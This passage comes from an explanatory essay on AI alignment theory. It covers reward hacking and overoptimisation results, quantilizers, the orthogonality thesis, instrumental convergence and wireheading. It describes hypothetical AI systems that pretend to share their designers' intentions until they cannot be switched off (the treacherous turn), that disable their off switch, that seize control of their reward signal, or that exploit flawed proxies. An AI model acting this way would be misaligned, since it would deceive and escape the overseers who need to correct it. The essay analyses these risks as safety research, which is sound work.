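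The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise its choices. One policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, which earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return but nearly halves the true return.

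Skalse and colleagues prove that this generally happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies identically. A designer whose proxy ranked all policies exactly as the true reward does would already have solved the specification problem.

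The theorem is so strict because expected return is linear. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted, its expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the reward function. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small step raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. When all stochastic policies are available, a system can take a small step in any direction, including that one.

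Restricting the set of policies helps only if it removes the freedom to take small steps in every direction. That freedom remains if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. A finite set of policies removes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set containing policies that behave differently, some non-constant proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. They don't show that a designer could find this proxy, or that it would be very useful.

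The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a single tiny reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever come across it. The definition also counts complex behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but is truly valuable, although training is unlikely to find it. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. In the new definition, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy leaves the true return lower than the reference policy's. This is closer to what engineers worry about, but experiments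 are needed to find out whether it happens.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2022, on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers were then training chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and checking it against people at every stage would have been expensive.

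The researchers therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It supplied the true scores and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

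To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its behaviour and that of the starting model. For best-of-n this is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

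The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and more labels. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they would have produced a steady rise. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The error then depends on which answers the optimiser selects, and Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors aren't independent. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment also leaves out the errors in people's labels, which matter in practice.

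*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same shape when the reward is a score on a rubric. In its medical runs, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

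Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could deliver. The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, which treats answers as independent normal draws, the attainable gain is at most

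σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data contain no more information for further optimisation to use. More data increases the available gain, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

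True performance does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose. The sample is small, but over the full run accuracy on a larger test fell by 43 percentage points. The KL divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007 at step 45, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers, so staying close to the starting model does not guarantee safety.

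Not every flawed proxy leads to a fall in true performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it does no harm, however strong the selection. A rising overall score can still hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots whose task success kept rising while one specific kind of failure became more common.

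### Limiting the optimisation

The obvious remedy is to stop early, and an earlier theorem showed that some intermediate amount of optimisation can beat none. In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that another common limit, penalising KL divergence from the starting model, worked much like early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also estimated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model along the way would help. If the constants stay the same, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score.

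A KL penalty does not reliably prevent training from exploiting heavy-tailed errors. With the 1/x² error used earlier, the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a million answers. If training raises this to once in a hundred and changes nothing else, the average proxy score rises by about 20, while the KL divergence is only 0.08. If training instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average rises by the same amount for a divergence of about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails the average proxy score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero, and the true value need not improve. Capping the reward prevents this, but it is a bad idea where extremes matter. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a gigantic one.

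The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising, limits optimisation in a different way. It starts from a baseline, which is a probability distribution over actions that people regard as reasonably safe, such as the actions a human would take in the same job. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its baseline probability. If q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1 per cent of the baseline by proxy score.

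The procedure discards some actions and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the baseline

A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This holds however thick the tails are and however the errors depend on the true value, and nobody has to specify the disaster. The same limit rules out the strategy that defeats the KL penalty, which made some answers 10,000 times as likely.

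The same limit applies to excellent actions. If a person would find the cure for a disease once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent finds it at most once in 10 million, even if the proxy scores the cure correctly. A smaller q raises this limit but weakens the guarantee against disaster in proportion. That guarantee also depends on the baseline. If people in that job cause a disaster once in a hundred decisions, the bound at 1 per cent does not rule out a disaster in every decision.

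Limiting the harm does not ensure a benefit either. Choosing from the top 0.1 per cent yields an expected true value of about 2.4 with normal errors, but about 0.06 with the 1/x² errors, because most of the options that then reach the top 0.1 per cent do so through large errors. A larger q would do better here, but choosing a good one requires knowing something about the tails.

The bound also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If a system quantilizes ten decisions separately, each at 1 per cent, the limit on harm is multiplied by 100 for each decision, which makes the limit useless. Quantilizing a whole ten-step plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but someone has to supply a safe baseline for whole plans, and the system can do no better than the best plan in that baseline.

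## Why a more capable system does not correct a wrong goal

Quantilizers and early stopping limit how hard a machine pursues a wrong proxy, but do not correct the proxy. It would be far better if a sufficiently intelligent machine noticed the mistake and corrected its own goal, but Bostrom thinks nobody should count on this. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be.

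"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, every point on the graph is a possible agent. Russell illustrates the idea with a self-driving car whose passenger can enter any address. Making the car a better driver will not cause it to reject addresses divisible by seventeen.

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He uses this definition to answer the objection that a truly rational being would also be good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is what would make a machine powerful.

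Bostrom allows some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that engineers could easily build them. We therefore can't infer from the thesis how likely real machines are to have any particular goal. For that, Bostrom relies on a separate claim that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That claim was more convincing in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing goals by hand, than it is for networks trained on human writing.

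Russell argues that a machine could not find the right goal by studying the world. He follows David Hume, who argued that nobody can deduce what ought to happen from facts about what does happen. For example, you could examine a chessboard and its pieces forever without discovering that the aim is checkmate, because the same set is also used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces.

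### A machine that understands and carries on

Bostrom's example of a machine told to make people smile shows why patching a goal is so hard. If its programmers forbid it to paralyse people's faces into smiles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls the facial muscles, as the IEET commentary recounts. If they instead ask it to make people happy, it can implant electrodes in their pleasure centres. Programmers overlook such methods because human habits of thought filter them out before anyone considers them, and a machine's search may have no such filter.

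The machine in these stories need not have misunderstood its instructions, though readers often assume it has. Bostrom writes: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, so what the programmers meant matters only where it helps achieve that goal.

Understanding people better doesn't correct a machine's wrong goal. Suppose its score is the number of smiles it produces per hour. Telling jokes would produce 60 and stimulating people's brains would produce 100. The machine also predicts whether its programmers would be horrified by the second plan. If this prediction improves from 60 per cent to 99.9 per cent, the second plan still scores 100, because horror isn't part of the score. The prediction affects the machine's choice only if horrified programmers might switch it off. It would then score higher by telling jokes until they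 could no longer switch it off, and only then stimulating brains. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Under these assumptions, a better understanding of human intentions makes the machine more dangerous, because it needs that understanding to pretend that it shares them.

The IEET commentary notes that the treacherous turn is hard to test, which is a problem for anyone who believes in it. If a safe machine and a patient, unsafe one would both behave well, then ordinary good behaviour is little evidence of which one we have.

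### Brooks, Pinker and Davis

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks Bostrom's scenario is impossible because a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would also understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell answers that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but nothing in its objective gives it a reason to avoid them. The scenario is therefore possible even if Brooks is right about what the machine would understand. Russell also calls such behaviour inevitable, which is true only if the machine fully maximises an objective that omits the harm to people.

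The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that goals are separate from intelligence. But he finds it inconceivable that a system could work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He regards balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence. Russell replies that a machine can balance the goals it has without caring about goals that nobody gave it.

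This reply to Pinker holds only if the machine has a fixed objective of its own. If the machine's goal is to do what its user means, greater intelligence would help it work out what that is, and it would make fewer blunders. Pinker and Russell therefore disagree less about intelligence than about what goal engineers will manage to give the machine.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that understanding ethics as people do is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom had stressed how hard it is to define moral terms using only mathematical operators and memory addresses. Davis replied that the same argument would show that machines can't be intelligent at all, which Bostrom does not believe. He added that a machine that is supposed to be a master manipulator must understand morality,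 because people distrust anyone who seems to have none. He could not see why it would be technically difficult to get a machine that understands morality to follow it.

Davis suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead, letting the machine read their biographies, and instructing it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They must be dead so that the machine can't manipulate their opinions. Davis meant this as a minimum standard that would rule out extermination and slavery, and said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that considered moral questions for itself.

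Davis was right about understanding, and he was early. His standard is also better designed than it looks. It limits what the machine may do instead of giving it a score to maximise, so the machine gains nothing by driving approval to an extreme. But to apply the limit, the machine must predict what the dead would have said. If it searches a huge number of plans for one that passes, it may find one that passes only because the prediction is wrong. Davis also assumes that a machine will adopt an instruction as a goal once it understands it, which Bostrom denies.

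### Might superintelligence be ethical by nature?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a more optimistic conclusion from premises that Bostrom accepts. He begins by pointing out that even the goal of making paperclips is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if no paper is left for it to hold. Nobody could settle every such case in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity must learn the details.

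Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal by adjusting its beliefs and goals until they cohere, or fit together. This is meant to answer the objection that a learner needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that meeting that standard would be its real final goal. He considers coherence substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal itself.

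He then argues that coherence extends to other people. Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts by treating the goals of its later selves as continuous with its own.

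Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Petersen extends this reasoning back to the people who built the machine and gave it a purpose. A machine still working out what "paperclip" means would consider why its designers wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Its designers are in turn connected to everyone else, and Petersen thinks that reconciling all these goals is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

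Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument does not apply to simple goals. If somebody can specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the tolerances, the machine has nothing left to learn about its goal.

The doubtful step in Petersen's argument is the one from the machine's goal back to its designers' purposes. Children often know exactly what their parents hoped for and coherently want something else. A machine could likewise represent its designers' purposes in detail but settle the vague parts of its own goal differently, for example by choosing whichever definition of "paperclip" allows the most paperclips. Petersen himself cites a philosopher's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering.

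Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine superior to people in every kind of reasoning could also reconsider its goals, and so would recognise that paperclips are not worth everything else. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the machine might be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to. Judged by its present goal, changing that goal would be a mistake because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

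People do change their final goals, which looks like a counterexample. One of Dung's answers is that an AI system's goal may be more like our drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers override their drive for food for something they value more. His better answer is that training may set an AI system's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, even if human goals don't work that way.

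The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström describes another way a machine could come to be moral. Suppose that objective moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. The machine would then be motivated to act morally. These premises are respectable. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and 41 per cent did so for the link between judgement and motivation.

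Dung grants all the premises but still rejects the conclusion. The claim that moral judgement motivates is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Philosophers who accept it agree that an ethics professor could write excellent papers and be unmoved by them, but they would say the professor's moral judgements aren't sincere. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, these philosophers would call its statement insincere, but that wouldn't prevent the killing.

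Dung does not answer Petersen's coherence argument, which is about how a machine acquires its goal and does not depend on moral knowledge being motivating. He also does not rule out Peter Railton's view that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the world in general may depend on each other. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, including a meaningless one. But his examples are mostly video games, and he accepts that nobody knows whether so many different rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some could, intelligence would constrain goals, though not necessarily to goals we would like.

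### What language models change

In Bostrom's story, programmers write the goal before the machine understands anything. The machine forms a correct concept of happiness only later, when it already has a different goal. Language models reverse this order. They gain a detailed grasp of words such as "happiness" from human text while developers can still retrain them or switch them off.

On one reading, this removes the hardest part of the problem. In 2014 nobody could say, even in principle, how to represent happiness inside a computer in a form that an optimiser could use. Developers can now ask a model whether an outcome would make people happy in the ordinary sense, and train another system on the answers. The model can easily judge whether a paralysed face is what people meant by "make us smile". The remaining problem would then be one of engineering, and Pinker and Davis's arguments would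 look much stronger than their critics allowed.

On the other reading, language models change little, because Bostrom's argument never assumed that the system would misunderstand its designers. A model that explains what a user meant shows the same understanding as his smile-maximiser. Whether it acts on that understanding depends on its training. Using a model's judgements as the training signal doesn't guarantee that it will, because those judgements contain errors that hard optimisation is likely to exploit.

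The first reading seems right about stating goals. Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation are now a poor guide to how things are likely to go wrong, because they depend on goals so crude that any current chatbot could point out the flaw. But developers may still be unable to reliably make a better statement of the goal into the goal the system pursues. To find out, we need cases where a system could score well by doing something it plainly understands nobody wanted. A system that can correctly describe what was intended, but still does the unwanted thing to score well, is behaving as Bostrom expected.

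### Why a harmless goal can have harmful means

People could tolerate the result if a machine kept a wrong goal but pursued it modestly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that there is no reason for AI systems to have an instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Pinker adds that natural selection produced the urge to dominate in one species of primate, and that people who fear it in machines are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

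Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the only thing that can go wrong is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch, the delay lowers its score by 0.02 but it is certain to succeed. Its expected score is then 0.98, so it disables the switch.

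The example assumes that the robot can predict and prevent the shutdown, and that its objective doesn't penalise doing so beyond the lost time. If the penalty for disabling the switch were above 0.1, the robot would leave it alone. Russell would keep the switch working by making the robot uncertain of its objective. Davis would instead use a signal to cut the power, through a device hidden inside the machine where the machine can't reach it. This might work for a robot that fetches coffee, but it is less promising for software that can copy itself to another computer.

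Bostrom generalises the point in his instrumental convergence thesis: some subgoals help with such a wide range of final goals, in such a wide range of situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five, and each has limits:

- Survival is useful to most agents, but for software with many copies, losing one copy may hardly matter.
- Bostrom thinks that keeping the present goal is even more basic than survival, but an agent might delete part of a goal that costs more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.
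- Better reasoning and more information improve decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need them, however, and some knowledge is useless to it.
- Better technology gets more out of the same inputs, unless it costs too much to develop or learn.
- Resources such as energy, matter and computers are useful for nearly any project. They may not be worth pursuing if the agent lacks cheap ways to acquire them or if equally powerful rivals already own them.

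Some writers call these "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge. He compares them to filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but people with all sorts of ambitions do it because not filing would get in their way.

A system with a modest goal may still use vast resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from other stars to build defences around the planet, or computers that plan improvements to it. Once it can make a probe that copies itself, all this takes roughly the resources needed to launch one probe, so even a tiny benefit might justify expanding without end. Discounting the future doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it reduces the weight given to the resources needed for a launch in 100 million years as well as the weight given to the benefit.

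### Ten paperclips

Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, which means building an enormous infrastructure to serve a simple goal. The obvious fix is to ask for less. The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if ten good paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. It has made ten and is 99.99 per cent sure of it, so its expected utility is 0.9999. It might have miscounted, or a clip might be faulty. Suppose each round of checking would find and correct nine in ten of the errors that remain:

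| Rounds of checking | Expected utility | Gain from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | – |
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |
| 3 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 |

The gains from repeated checking shrink quickly but never reach zero. If checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, checking again is always better than stopping. Eventually it may need better instruments or larger computers to check for more obscure mistakes, and those take resources.

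The result depends on checking carrying no penalty. If each round subtracts 0.000001 from the agent's score, the agent checks twice and stops, because a third round would gain less than that. Designers can easily add a penalty for electricity or time, and in most real systems someone pays for these. But the penalty must cover everything people would mind losing, or the agent will give no weight to whatever it leaves out. This is the same problem as the omitted goods in the three-good example.

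The agent might instead settle for "good enough", which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing and thought was how people usually decide. The IEET commentary considers two versions. In the first, the designers set a target range, such as between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom replies that the agent can never be completely certain that it has reached the range, so it keeps working to reduce its doubt. This is correct, but such an agent is maximising the probability of meeting a target rather than satisficing.

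In the second version, the agent stops once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success. The table then no longer applies, because an agent at 99.99 per cent has no reason to check again. Bostrom still worries that the agent might reach 95 per cent by a method no human would choose. Running a small factory and converting a continent into factories would both meet the threshold, and the threshold alone gives the agent no reason to prefer the small factory.

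This is a much weaker objection than the first. A satisficer has no reason to avoid converting the continent, but unlike a maximiser, it has no reason to do it either. Designers can therefore have the agent consider ordinary plans first and take the first one that meets the threshold. A quantilizer similarly picks from actions that people might have taken anyway. The threshold also limits the agent's usefulness, since many tasks people care about, such as curing a disease, have no obvious level at which everyone would want the work to stop.

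One reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that a machine that can't understand this condition can't be expected to understand "paperclip" either. This is a good objection to anyone who imagines goals written in English, but "paperclip" is easier to define precisely than the condition is. An engineer can specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and tolerances. Making anything disturbs the world a little, so to define the condition, somebody has to decide which disturbances matter.

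### The Riemann example

Bostrom's other famous example of infrastructure profusion is a machine whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Superintelligence*, the machine converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

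The example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits the result to patient prompting of an unreleased model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account that he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

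Solving the problem did not require turning the solar system into computing hardware, so a machine can be capable enough to solve it without causing the catastrophe that Bostrom described. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) goes further and suggests that systems this capable and well behaved might help to work out how to make AI safe. It points out that Claude worked for long periods without supervision, and neither gave up nor broke into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution.

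Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, sees the proof as a warning. He compares it to a company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. His warning is about how fast capabilities are growing, so it is compatible with everything Snider observed about Claude's behaviour.

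The proof is weak evidence about Bostrom's actual argument, in which the machine's final goal is to settle the hypothesis and it has the power to rebuild the solar system. We have no reason to think that proving the hypothesis was Claude's final goal rather than a task it was helping someone with, and Claude could not have built computronium. But the episode does count against a careless version of the argument, in which giving a powerful system a hard problem is enough to cause a catastrophe. It also left a small doubt like the one in the ten paperclips example, since the proof could still be wrong, but only if all the checking programs share an unnoticed bug. Bostrom's machine would have kept building computers to rule that out, while the mathematicians were satisfied and moved on to trying to understand the proof.

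### How convergent are the subgoals?

Bostrom supports instrumental convergence with examples, and philosophers have asked whether it holds more generally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices a superintelligent agent would be more likely to make if its desires were drawn at random. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and choose options that give it more choices later. He found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these three tendencies give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

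A simple example reproduces the preference for later choices. Suppose four outcomes are possible and the agent's utilities for them are random. Shutting down leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose among the other three. The best outcome is among those three in 75 per cent of cases, so three in four agents prefer to stay on. If staying on leads to only one fixed outcome, the figure drops to 50 per cent, which shows that the preference comes from the choice that staying on provides rather than from survival itself.

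The tendency to avoid chance is smaller. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and its utility for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It picks the coin toss about 29 per cent of the time instead of a third, because averaging two utilities makes a very high value less likely. An attempt to seize power would usually leave a lot to chance, so this tendency may count slightly against Bostrom's conclusion.

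A defender of Bostrom can reply that resources matter because they create later choices. Money buys many different things, so an agent that prefers having options should often prefer having money. This restores part of Bostrom's list, but only where the agent could use the extra options and would not lose others by pursuing them. For example, a company's software that moved money without permission might soon have fewer choices.

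The other reply is that an AI system's goals come from training rather than a random draw. Developers train systems to complete long and difficult tasks, and computers, money and continued operation are more likely to help with goals that fit this training than with random goals. This seems right to me about the tasks, but developers also train systems to stay within budgets and to stop when told.

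Davis disputes a different assumption, that great intelligence brings nearly unlimited power. Human brains brought spectacular power, but the much larger growth in brain size earlier in evolution did not. An agent can have good reason to acquire the world's resources and still be unable to. In the coffee example, a robot that cannot reach the switch scores 0.9, however much it would gain by disabling the switch.

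## Whether training on a reward gives a system the goal of reward

The coffee-fetching robot and the paperclip maker have exactly the goals their designers wrote, but the designers of a trained network write only its reward. The standard account of the danger often treats that reward as the network's goal. If this is right, a capable system may have little reason to do the task, because it could get the same reward by manipulating the reward signal directly.

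### Taking over the signal

Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. Bostrom counts it as a perverse instantiation of the goal "maximise your reward signal". *Superintelligence 12* explains that animals also act on the outside world to reach internal states, but a machine that can edit its own internal states can reach them more directly.

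The taxi that earns 100 points on arrival could rewrite the program that awards the points, or it could feed the program false data showing the taxi at the airport. The first is usually called reward function tampering and the second reward function input tampering (Fourie, 2025, *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*).

A machine that did this and then did nothing else would be useless but harmless. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason to expect worse in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn what its goal is from what it observes. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent can form two hypotheses that fit everything it has seen: that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is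 the number in front of the camera.

The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by holding up a card with a high number on it. If the reward goes up, the camera hypothesis was right. No observation can count against that hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. An agent that wants reward then has a reason to take permanent control of the camera and stop people from taking it back. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

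The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and that it plans rationally under uncertainty. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis, and that testing the two hypotheses takes few resources. Finally, it must be possible to seize the reward signal, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to prevent this. These assumptions are plausible for a system far more capable than we are, though it is hard to judge whether the system has such a bias without knowing how it learned.

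But the conclusion also assumes that the agent acts for the sake of future reward, which is true of the idealised agent by definition. A person can understand exactly how heroin would affect their brain and still not want it. A trained network might likewise model the source of its reward perfectly and still not pursue that reward.

### What a policy-gradient update does

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training on a reward should not normally be expected to give a system the goal of reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A taxi that was a reward optimizer would rather have the 100 points than be at the airport.

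The argument depends on what reward does during training. In a policy-gradient method, the system tries something, the designers' program computes a reward R, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, ∇ log π is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The reward only scales the step, so the network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

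Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a piece of rubbish in the bin or ignore it, and its only parameters are a score for each option. If α is 1 and the robot earns 1 point for using the bin, the chance that it uses the bin next time rises from 50 to 73 per cent. In a real network, the update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, perhaps something like "if that looks like rubbish, grab it". Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

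The robot could also press a button worth 10 points, but it does so only once in a million tries. On average, an update changes an option's score in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for the bin and 0.000001 × 9.5 for the button, which is about 26,000 times smaller. The robot will therefore almost certainly learn to favour the bin before it learns anything about the button.

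If the robot did press the button early on, the update would make it much more likely to press again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. By then, a robot that cares about tidy rooms has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make the robot care about buttons instead, and the rooms would stay dirty. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that such a robot might still want to control the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. Taking control for that reason would also be dangerous, but it isn't wireheading.

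Turner disputes the reply that, because training selects for high reward, it must select for systems that want reward. He points out that evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns points only by reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking points.

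Another reply is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly updates each value using the values of the situations that can follow. If a drug on the other side of the world gives enough reward, an agent following the table will eventually go there to get it. These proofs assume that the algorithm takes every situation into account. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon die, so Turner thinks we can learn little about real systems from the theorems.

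*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in response to the debate, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward *is* the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, and winning is what its reward measures. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. This is a large concession if future systems plan more.

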